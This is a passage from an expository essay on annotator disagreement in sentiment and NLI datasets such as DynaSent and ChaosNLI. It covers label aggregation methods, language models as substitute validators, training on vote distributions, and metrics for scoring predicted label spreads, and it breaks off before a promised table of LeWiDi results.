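The model also assumes that every example has exactly one true label. According to Xu and Jurgens, methods of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators and not to an ambiguous example. Only three of five validators called "This concept is really cool in name only" negative, but Dawid and Skene's method might return "negative" with a probability of 97%. That would be the estimated probability that "negative" is the correct label, assuming one label is correct, and not the share of people who read the sentence that way.

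In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested what happens when the assumption is false. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority group. Each of 500 items received five votes between two possible labels. The groups held opposite opinions on some items, and some annotators answered at random part of the time. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related ones recovered the majority group's labels well, but all five did worse at recovering the minority's labels as the groups disagreed more often.

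Under majority voting with five annotators per item, minority annotators hold a majority of the votes on only about 6% of items when the groups disagree and everyone answers sincerely. More sophisticated methods can also give low competence scores to annotators who sincerely disagree. MACE, a relative of Dawid and Skene's method, estimates how often each annotator answers carelessly. Its competence scores correlated with the true values at 0.58, compared with 0.81 for the model that Ivey and colleagues propose, which infers a separate true label for each group.

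The simulation favors their model somewhat because it generated the data much as the model assumes, with everyone in a group holding the same opinion unless they answer carelessly. The model also has to be given each annotator's group, and DynaSent's researchers would have had to decide which groups matter for reading restaurant reviews. Still, the older methods' failure doesn't depend on this advantage, because a procedure that returns one label per item cannot represent two groups that disagree.

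A model trained later may not recover the minority labels that the vote removed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined three models trained on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. On posts the annotators disagreed on, about 70% of the models' predictions matched the majority label, even though one model had learned to predict each annotator's labels separately.

### Language models as validators

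A language model could label every sentence in DynaSent for a fraction of what the crowdworkers cost, but whether it should depends heavily on the task, according to Omar, Dror and colleagues' *AltRA-Test* (2026). For each item, their test draws three human votes at random, replaces one with the model's answer and checks whether agreement across the dataset gets worse. They repeat this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if they can be statistically confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Fleiss' kappa but also handles missing votes and ordered labels such as star ratings.

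Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95. The test often needed only about 100 items, so it would be practical for a benchmark's organizers to try it before they stop using human validators.

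The dataset closest to DynaSent is CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews. All 11 models tested on it passed, including ones small enough to run on a laptop. Agreement among humans was 0.72, and it rose to between 0.77 and 0.79 when a model replaced one person. For ordinary sentiment, a language model may well be as good a validator as another crowdworker, but no model passed on Measuring Hate Speech.

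Most models that passed the test raised agreement, presumably because they gave the conventional answer more consistently than a person would. Omar and colleagues regard this as an improvement when the aim is a single label, but when the aim is to record how people differ, they recommend a stricter version of the test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much.

They found a similar problem with DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people from different backgrounds rated for safety. Four models, each using its best prompt, passed when the researchers drew votes from all the raters. Only one passed when they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A model can also pass because the people are poor annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the test,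 warns that researchers could pick weak annotators to make a model look good, and asks them always to report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

Adversarial data are harder for a model to validate than these datasets, because writers choose sentences that a model misreads, and the validating model may misread them in the same way. It would then agree with the target model's label, and the organizers would discard a real model error as the writer's mistake. The most valuable examples, which expose a weakness common to many models, would be the most likely to be discarded. Omar and colleagues note that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators. Passing the test on ordinary restaurant reviews is also weak evidence of how well a model would judge sentences written to deceive one. Until someone runs the test on adversarial examples, it is safer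 to let models handle the easy cases and have people vote on every apparent error.

### Human validators who ask a language model

Answers collected from crowdworkers may now come from a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had. These figures could be too low because researchers may have missed some cases, or too high because people who had run into the problem may have been keener to answer the survey. Nine respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

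Velutharambath and colleagues cite earlier studies that tried to measure more directly how many crowdworkers use language models. A 2023 study estimated that 30% to 40% did so on a writing task. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

The researchers who noticed it mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast answers, each mentioned by 64%. Neither is proof, and automatic detectors are also unreliable. Of the 44, 57% excluded the suspect answers, while 14% kept at least some of them without special treatment. Common precautions included warnings and attention checks, and about a third of those who took precautions disabled copying and pasting.

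All this concerns people who write text, such as the writers in an adversarial round. Validators leave even less evidence of using a language model, because they only click on a label instead of writing text. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them consult one.

Validators' use of chatbots could have a large effect on a vote. If two of the five validators paste the earlier example, which 70% of people would call negative, into the same chatbot and it answers "negative", only two of the other three have to agree for the sentence to enter DynaSent's test set. Its chance of getting in rises from 53% to 78%. Kappa would go up too. Screening by agreement with the majority would tend to rank the two chatbot users above a careful reader who disagreed, and Dawid and Skene's method would count their matching answers as evidence of skill.

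## Why annotators disagree about sentiment

High agreement can be misleading, as when several validators consult the same chatbot, but disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Bowman and Dahl (2021) write in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that disagreement can come from careless labels, unclear instructions or legitimate differences of interpretation. As an example of the last, they ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

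Each cause needs its own remedy. Several votes per example can outweigh most careless labels, and pilot work can expose most gaps in the instructions. Neither removes legitimate disagreement, so Bowman and Dahl suggest either discarding such examples or no longer requiring a single label for them. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) divides the causes in NLI in much the same way, grouping ten categories under uncertain sentence meaning, underspecified guidelines and annotator behavior.

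### What a split vote can reveal

Four of the five DynaSent validators labeled "Lots of trash cans" neutral, and one labeled it mixed. The mixed label looks like a mistake, because it's hard to find both praise and criticism in the phrase.

In DynaSent, three validators labeled "The only downside was service was a little slow" mixed and two labeled it negative. The sentence mentions only a fault, but "only downside" implies that everything else was fine. The instructions don't explain whether to count what a sentence merely implies. Instructions can also have a gap where validators agree unanimously. All five called "I bought a new car and met with an accident" negative, although the instructions put factual statements without evaluation under "no sentiment".

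The disagreement over "Prices are basically like garage sale prices" seems more likely to reflect a real difference of interpretation. Three validators called it positive, one neutral and one negative. A bargain hunter would be pleased, but someone else might read the comparison as a criticism of the shop.

These explanations for the votes are guesses, because a vote records only the label. The negative vote on the garage sale sentence could be a slip, and the person who labeled the trash can sentence mixed may have pictured a park that was clean but ugly.

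Carelessness could explain many of the lone dissenting votes in the training data of DynaSent's first round, but probably not most of the sentences without a majority. Suppose every sentence had one obvious label, and each validator independently picked one of the other three at random 5% of the time. About 20% of sentences would then get a 4–1 vote, but only 0.1% would have no majority. With a 20% error rate, only about 5% would have no majority. In the actual data, about 11% had no majority, even after Potts and colleagues dropped votes from the people who agreed least with the majority.

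### What "neutral" means

Potts and colleagues gave validators these definitions and examples:

| Label | What the sentence conveys | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The author's "positive evaluative sentiment" | "This is an under-appreciated little gem of a movie." |
| Negative | The author's "negative evaluative sentiment" | "The screen on this device is a little too bright." |
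| No sentiment | Nothing about the author's positive or negative sentiment | "The book is 972 pages long." |
| Mixed sentiment | Both kinds of sentiment, "with no clear overall sentiment" | "The waiting room is drab but the examination rooms are cheery enough." |

In the published data, "no sentiment" became "neutral". Whether a text is mixed or negative depends on how the reader weighs its praise against its complaints. According to the instructions, a description of a restaurant with delicious entrees but service too bad to make a visit worthwhile is negative, because the complaint outweighs the praise. Validators had to weigh the two themselves for "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses", and they split three to two between mixed and negative.

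Older datasets that treat three stars as neutral combine mixed reviews with reviews from customers who had no strong opinion or couldn't decide. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, readers rated sentences written by critics, so a middle rating can also mean that the reader wasn't sure what the critic thought.

Such a neutral category is hard to learn. Model 0's F1 scores for neutral were 59.4 on Yelp reviews and 53.7 on Amazon reviews, compared with 87 to 91 for the other two labels. On DynaSent's first round, Model 1 scored 83.5 for neutral, slightly higher than for positive or negative. The comparison favors DynaSent, since Model 1 had trained on sentences from the same round and the test set contains only sentences with near-unanimous votes. Still, it shows that a neutral category does not have to be harder to learn than the others.

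### Relabeling the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

To check their explanation, Potts and colleagues sent the Treebank's development set through their own validation process. Each row shows what became of the sentences that had a given label in the Treebank:

| Treebank label | Sentences | Now positive | Now negative | Now neutral | Now mixed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 444 | 367 | 5 | 23 | 34 | 15 |
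| Negative | 428 | 2 | 359 | 8 | 35 | 24 |
| Neutral | 229 | 64 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 25 |

(Another table in the paper gives 228 neutral sentences instead of 229.)

The validators confirmed 83% of the positive labels and 84% of the negative ones, but only 19% of the neutral ones. Just seven sentences switched between positive and negative. One of them, "Nothing is sacred in this gut-buster", went from negative to positive on a 3–2 vote, perhaps because not everyone knows that a gut-buster is a very funny film.

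Potts and colleagues stress that many of the Treebank's neutral sentences turned out to be mixed or had no majority label. This was true of 64 of the 229 neutral sentences (28%), about twice the share among the positive and negative sentences. But the validators judged 121 of the neutral sentences (53%) to be simply positive or negative, and 69 of the 108 sentences newly labeled mixed had not originally been neutral. Mixed feelings labeled as neutral therefore explain only part of the mismatch.

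Some of the 121 look like mistakes in the Treebank. "Barely gets off the ground" was labeled neutral there, but all five validators called it negative. All five also gave a positive label to a recommendation to see a film "at the very least for its spasms of absurdist humor".

Other labels may have changed because the annotators were answering a different question. The Treebank's readers rated sentences on a five-point scale, where faint praise belongs near the middle. DynaSent's labels ignore strength, so even a screen that is only "a little too bright" counts as negative. A lukewarm sentence therefore moves out of neutral without anyone making a mistake. The validators didn't rate the strength of sentiment, so their votes can't show how many of the 121 sentences moved for this reason.

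Potts and colleagues think the comparison favors their labels. It does if "neutral" is supposed to mean that the author expresses no opinion. But the five-point scale has an advantage for predicting how favorable a review is, because it separates faint praise from raves.

### Training a model on a new meaning

The change in meaning also caused trouble in training. Potts and colleagues considered building Model 1 by continuing to train Model 0 on the new data instead of starting again from RoBERTa. This would have taken less compute, but the resulting models were worse, mainly because they did very badly on neutral examples.

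To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned Model 0 on random samples of increasing size from the first-round data. They stopped each run after five passes through the data without improvement on the Treebank. As the samples grew, F1 on DynaSent rose for all three labels. On the older datasets, F1 for positive and negative stayed high and dipped only slightly with the largest samples, but F1 for neutral fell drastically.

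Potts and colleagues attribute most of this to label shift, meaning that the same label has different definitions in the old and new data. A model that has learned DynaSent's definition of neutral won't necessarily apply that label to a mixed three-star review, but any other answer is scored as an error on the older datasets. This explanation fits the pattern well, since a model that was simply forgetting its earlier training would probably have got worse on all three labels. However, the developers of this test also associate the pattern with annotation artifacts. If label shift was the cause, many of the fine-tuned model's apparent errors would be correct under the relabeled Treebank's new labels, but Potts and colleagues don't report checking this.

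Label shift is a less obvious explanation for Model 1's losses on Yelp and Amazon. They trained that model from scratch on old and new data together, and its scores for neutral hardly changed:

| Test set | Positive, Model 0 → 1 | Negative, Model 0 → 1 | Neutral, Model 0 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 90.5 → 83.1 | 89.1 → 79.6 | 59.4 → 56.6 |
| Amazon | 89.4 → 83.3 | 86.6 → 78.8 | 53.7 → 55.4 |
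| Treebank | 89.0 → 88.6 | 84.1 → 84.4 | 43.5 → 45.2 |

The losses were in the positive and negative categories. A new definition of neutral could contribute, because labeling a four-star review neutral lowers the score for positive. A simpler possible explanation is Model 1's training data, which contained few lukewarm reviews labeled positive or negative. To avoid ambiguity, the researchers had removed all two-star and four-star reviews from the Yelp and Amazon training data, but the test sets still included such reviews, labeled negative and positive respectively.

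### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

Five votes are too few to show whether a split would persist among a larger group. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied this for NLI in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They had 50 raters judge each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, using a slider to indicate how likely one sentence was to be true given the other. They removed 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. They then rescaled the ratings because people differ in how they use a slider. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

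Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether each pair had one right answer that people missed by varying amounts, in which case the ratings would form a single bell curve around it. They set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted both a single curve and a combination of curves to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better. One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of the pairs, a second curve had a weight above 0.2, so more than a fifth of the ratings formed a separate cluster. Where the two models differed, the one with more curves usually predicted the unseen ratings better, so the same split appeared among other raters. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

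Giving annotators more context can make them disagree more. In one experiment, researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and changed one word in each, then had people compare just the two words, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph and the changed sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. When raters saw only "boating" and "picnicking", they mostly agreed that one might or might not involve the other, but when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it ruled out a picnic.

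Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could explain some of the extra variance. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than cluster them, and the evidence for separate clusters was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result preliminary, but it is still a reason not to assume that DynaSent's validators would have agreed if they had read the whole review. A review may help more than a Wikipedia paragraph does, though, because its other sentences often make the author's opinion plain.

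Stable clusters make random carelessness an unlikely cause of disagreement, but they don't rule out unclear instructions. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately gave raters little instruction. Some raters may have consistently applied strict logic while others consistently considered what usually happens. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers need to find out why people differ, as well as record the spread of their answers.

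### Asking for opinions or enforcing a rule

Researchers can change how much annotators disagree by changing the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, under which annotators give their own judgment, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a rule. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, all of whom labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose difficult posts, on which an earlier set of three annotators had split two to one.

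| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators who were asked for an objective judgment and given only a short definition did not agree measurably more than those who gave their own opinion, and the disagreements in both groups tended to be about the same posts. The detailed guidelines did increase agreement.

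DynaSent's instructions, with four brief definitions and six examples, look more like the short definition than the detailed guidelines. Sentiment in reviews is less contentious than hate speech, so we can't use the hate speech experiment to predict how much DynaSent would have gained from longer instructions. Longer instructions might have settled cases such as "The only downside was service was a little slow", but someone would have had to choose the rule. For example, if the rule were to ignore everything a sentence only implies, validators could all agree on "negative", but many readers would still find the label wrong.

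Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate, because a company enforcing a content policy needs consistent labels, while a researcher studying opinion needs to see how annotators differ. They object to datasets that don't deliberately choose either approach and end up in "an undesirable middle ground without a clear downstream use". DynaSent is arguably one of them. Its near-unanimous test set would suit a dataset with a strict labeling rule, but its rule is loose. Its published votes would work better as a survey if the screening had not removed some of the dissent.

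*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they used for each label, since this information is otherwise lost. If one DynaSent validator had cited the rule about complaints that outweigh praise and another the rule about balanced opinions, the researchers could have distinguished a disagreement about the rules from a wrong click.

### Who the annotators are

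Some differences of interpretation are related to people's beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about themselves. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. People who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly tended to rate these five posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did people who were more conservative (−0.44). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate them as more racist (0.53).

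Annotators' identity mattered less than their attitudes. Women rated the posts as more racist than men did by about a third of a standard deviation, a correlation of roughly 0.17. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts, though Black participants found them somewhat more offensive. The strongest correlation, with racist beliefs, is partly unsurprising because the scale for those beliefs measures things like denial of racial inequality, which is close to what the posts expressed. In a second study, six people rated each of 571 posts, and attitudes again stood out for the anti-Black posts, although the associations were weaker.

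In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) tried to predict which texts in DynaSent and four other datasets people would disagree about. Using the text alone, their RoBERTa model had an F1 of 74.9 when predicting whether a DynaSent sentence had any dissenting vote. That is not very impressive, since always predicting a dissent would score 75 if 60% of the sentences had one.

DynaSent doesn't record validators' demographics, so Wan and colleagues tested the effect of demographics on two of the other datasets. On posts labeled for offensiveness, F1 rose from 66.0 to 85.6 when the model was given the text with one annotator's age, race, gender and politics, but it did not rise when the model was given the same details for all of a post's annotators at once. Demographics may therefore not have caused the gain. The researchers point out that the first format gives the model more training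 examples, because it repeats each post once per annotator. The model could also have memorized the answer if copies of one post ended up in both the training and test data.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that demographics explain little of the difference between individual votes. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in three datasets on offensive or unsafe language, no single characteristic, such as age or gender, accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in votes on the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most about three percentage points more often than two people from different groups. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found detectable but generally small associations for election-related posts. The association between political ideology and labeling a post as hate speech was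 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Annotators' demographics can have a small effect on labels overall but a large one for a particular group. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and random error together. Gender and age made no significant difference, but the odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 6% of those for the comparison group.

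Earlier studies may have mistaken individual habits for group differences. If a dataset's few older annotators each label hundreds of texts and two of them are unusually strict, older people in general will appear strict. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, accounted for this by giving every annotator and every text their own baseline in the statistical model. With these baselines, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself in the two datasets they analyzed in full, although the creators of one dataset had reported such effects. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the texts, and some annotator characteristics mattered only in combination with wording. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

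Most of this research concerns offensive language, where one would expect identity to matter more than it does for restaurant reviews. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) included sentiment among their five tasks, with 60,654 labels from 1,481 people. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict how a particular person would label a text. Giving the model the person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, but giving it an ID number for the person improved them much more. Neither helped for people not in the training data. The small gain from demographics came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics. That combination worked like an ID number, so the model had learned some individuals' habits and almost nothing about how groups differ.

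Wang and colleagues argue that such tests look for group differences in individual votes, where they are hardest to see. When researchers average the votes of many people, individual quirks largely cancel out, but systematic differences between groups remain. Demographic information did not help their trained models predict individual votes on offensiveness, but it did help them estimate the share of all annotators who would call a text offensive, reducing the mean squared error from 0.120 to 0.075. Part of that gain may have nothing to do with knowledge about groups. A model that sees only the text will usually give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its estimate tends toward 0% or 100%. Almost any added detail that made its answers vary could bring the estimate closer to a real split.

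## How to train and score on the full spread of labels

DynaSent's training sentences come with all five validators' votes, so a model can learn from disagreement as well as from the majority label. Potts and colleagues repeated each sentence once per vote. If four validators called a sentence positive and one called it neutral, the training data contained four positive copies and one neutral copy. Models trained this way were consistently slightly better than models trained on majority labels, although the researchers give no figures.

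The models trained on copied votes may have done better partly because they had more sentences to learn from, as well as more information about each one. A model with three labels can't use the majority label of a sentence that has none, or whose majority label is "mixed". In the first round, that excludes 13,971 of the 94,459 training sentences. Copying the votes restores them all, which adds 17% to the number of sentences the model can train on.

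### What the copies do to training

A classifier gives each label a probability, and training adjusts the model to lower a penalty called the loss. For a single correct label, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When a sentence appears in several copies, the average loss over the copies is

loss = −Σ *y*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

where *y*ⱼ is the share of copies with label *j* and *p*ⱼ is the model's probability for that label. This is the cross-entropy between the votes and the prediction. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) gives the same formula for both kinds of training. With a majority label, *y* is 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else.

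The sentence with four positive votes and one neutral vote can be trained on its vote shares or on its majority label. With the vote shares, the loss is lowest when the model gives positive 80% and neutral 20%. That model has a loss of 0.50, while a model that gives them 99% and 1% has a loss of 0.93. With the majority label, the 80% model has a loss of 0.22 and the 99% model has a loss of only 0.01, so training keeps pushing the model toward certainty even though one reader in five voted neutral.

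### When one mixed vote becomes two

Model 1 had no "mixed" label, so Potts and colleagues turned each mixed vote into two copies of the sentence, one labeled positive and one negative. For example, three validators labeled "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses" mixed and two labeled it negative. The mixed votes became three positive and three negative copies, and the negative votes added two more negative copies. The model therefore trained on eight copies, which gave it a target of 3/8 positive and 5/8 negative.

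| Votes | Positive copies | Negative copies | Target for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mixed, two negative | 3 | 5 | 37.5% positive, 62.5% negative |
| Two positive, three negative | 2 | 3 | 40% positive, 60% negative |
| Five mixed | 5 | 5 | 50% positive, 50% negative |

The top two rows give almost the same target, but they describe different situations. In the first, no validator thought the sentence about the hostesses was simply positive. In the second, two validators thought the sentence was positive and three thought it was negative. In the bottom row, five people who agree completely produce the same target as an evenly split group. When the trained model later gives a sentence even odds of being positive or negative, nobody can tell whether it is predicting mixed feelings in the sentence or disagreement among annotators.

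The extra copies also give such sentences more weight. The sentence about the hostesses counts eight times in training and a plain complaint five times, while a sentence that everyone calls mixed counts ten times. Across the first round's training data, mixed votes are 8% of all votes but produce 16% of the copies. Giving each of a mixed vote's two copies half the weight would fix this, and the target for the hostess sentence would become 30% positive and 70% negative. The targets would still confuse mixed feelings with disagreement. Separating the two would require a fourth label, which the older datasets in Model 1's training data don't have.

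### One prediction per annotator

A label distribution also doesn't show who cast which vote. If the same validator always sees sarcasm when others don't, a model could learn that habit, but only if the data link each person's votes.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models to predict each annotator's label separately. They used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled as hateful or not by about three of 18 annotators. Their best design passes each post through one shared BERT model and then 18 small output layers, one per annotator. Each annotator's labels adjust that annotator's layer and the shared model, and training skips missing labels. To get a single answer for a new post, the researchers take a majority vote of the 18 predictions.

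| Method | F1 on the majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model with one output layer per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Voting after prediction worked slightly better than voting before training and took almost no extra computation. The separate models did worst, probably because some annotators had labeled too few posts to train one.

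The advantage was less clear on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labeled for emotions by 82 people. The shared model beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, the shared model did better on four, but the two models' results still largely overlapped. DynaSent would be a harder case, since many of its validators labeled very few sentences.

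The predicted votes were more useful for finding contested examples. The variance of the 18 predictions tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence did. It also helped flag mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, it averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it didn't. But finding contested examples may not require a separate output for each annotator, because a simpler model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well.

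### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict each annotator's labels, someone has to decide whose labels count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person who deploys the model decide by specifying a jury. A jury for a forum's comment filter might have six seats for women and six for men.

The training data were 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts an annotator's rating from the comment, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. It combines a language model with the kind of system that recommends films, since predicting how someone will rate an unfamiliar comment resembles predicting how they will rate a film. To judge a comment, the system draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each one and returns the median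 of those averages. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

On comments outside its training data, the jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard model that makes one prediction per comment was off by 0.90. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so group information accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest comes from information about individual annotators. This fits the finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that an annotator's ID number helps a model much more than demographics do. The standard model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

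Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool of annotators behind the original labels, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This change shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because that depends on who ought to decide.

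### Scoring a predicted distribution

Accuracy can't reward a model for correctly predicting how readers split between labels. Suppose that 60% of readers call a sentence negative, 30% neutral and 10% positive. Model A gives those labels probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, while model B gives them 65%, 25% and 10%. Both choose "negative", so both score 100% accuracy on this sentence.

Cross-entropy, the same formula as in training, does separate them, and so do two simpler measures that *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares, Σ |*p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ|, and the soft Brier score adds up the squares of those gaps. Lower is better in every row below except accuracy.

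| Measure | Model A | Model B | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Soft Brier score | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0 |

Cross-entropy has an awkward feature here, in that even a perfect prediction scores 0.90. The lowest possible value depends on how much people disagree, so the average partly measures the dataset. Kullback–Leibler divergence subtracts that minimum. It still becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that even one person chose. Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, *m*:

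JSD = √(½ KL(*y*, *m*) + ½ KL(*p*, *m*))

With logarithms to base 2, as in the table, it runs from 0 to 1.

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that the choice of measure can change which model comes out ahead. It also warns that a model can get a good distance score on contested examples with two labels by answering 50% to everything, because the vote on these examples is always near 50–50. The remedy is to also check whether the model can tell contested examples from clear ones.

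### Five votes or a hundred

All these measures treat the recorded votes as the truth, but a handful of votes is only a small sample of opinion. If a share *p* of all readers would choose a label, the share among *n* random readers has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the true share of annotators who would choose a label is 60%, the standard error of the observed share is 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100. With only five votes, a true 60–40 split can easily appear as 80–20 or 40–60.

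This also affects the scores. When readers truly divide 60–40 between two labels, a model that predicts exactly 60–40 has an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the votes of five people, and a model that always answers 50–50 has a distance of 0.40. With 100 votes, the distances are 0.08 and 0.20. Five votes barely distinguish a perfect prediction from an uninformed one on such sentences, though averaging over a great many sentences would still show the difference.

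DynaSent's published votes also have this problem. In addition, its test sets contain only sentences with at most one dissenting annotator, so they would mostly reward a model for being confident.

Nie, who had also led the work on ANLI, built ChaosNLI with Zhou and Bansal (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). The dataset has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples, enough to estimate the spread of labels. About two-thirds of the examples come from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets, where the researchers chose ones on which the original five annotators had split three to two. The remaining 1,532 come from a related task in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for a short story.

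The researchers screened out careless annotators with questions that nearly everyone answers alike. People had to get five right to start, and about 40% of those who tried the inference test failed. One in ten of the later questions was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these.

The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MultiNLI ones. When five people split three to two between two labels, the chance that the less popular label won equals the share of all people who would choose it. The change rates are therefore about what we would expect if 70% to 75% of people typically favored the leading label, and they aren't evidence that the original annotators were careless. Other examples stayed contested, such as one with the context "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" and the hypothesis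 that the person is falling to safety, which got 50 votes for entailment and 50 for neutral.

The models of 2020 were bad at predicting these splits. The table shows results on the MultiNLI examples for RoBERTa and for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT:

| Prediction | Accuracy on the new majority label | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 63.5% | 0.87 | 0.31 |
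| DistilBERT | 51.0% | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| The same probability for every label | not applicable | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Labels from 100 other people | 86% | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The more accurate model was no better at predicting the spread, and ignoring the text worked better than using either model. Nobody had trained these models to predict a distribution, so the result is better evidence about the usual training on single labels than about what such models could learn. The last row shows that the splits are stable, since a second group of 100 people reproduced them closely.

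Models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the examples people agreed on most to about 50% on the most contested ones. Nie, Zhou and Bansal question whether trying to raise accuracy on the contested examples is worthwhile. When people split almost evenly, a higher score mostly means that the model is better at guessing which label narrowly won.

### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, a series of shared tasks called Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi, has let researchers compare methods on common data. The first edition combined six datasets, including image data, but only the one on humor was subjective. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the second edition, covered only subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language. More than 130 groups registered and 30 submitted predictions.

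The third edition was smaller, with 15 teams, but it tested more. As Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, teams could predict the label distribution for each text, the label each annotator gave, or both. The organizers dropped cross-entropy because earlier research had found that it behaved counterintuitively. They used Manhattan distance for irony and inference, and Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase, which people had rated on a scale. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the teams, explains Wasserstein distance as the work needed to turn one distribution into the other, meaning the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If everyone rates a text 5, a prediction of 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 1 and a prediction of 1 has a distance of 4, while the Manhattan distance is the same for both.

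These are the scores for predicted distributions, where lower is better:

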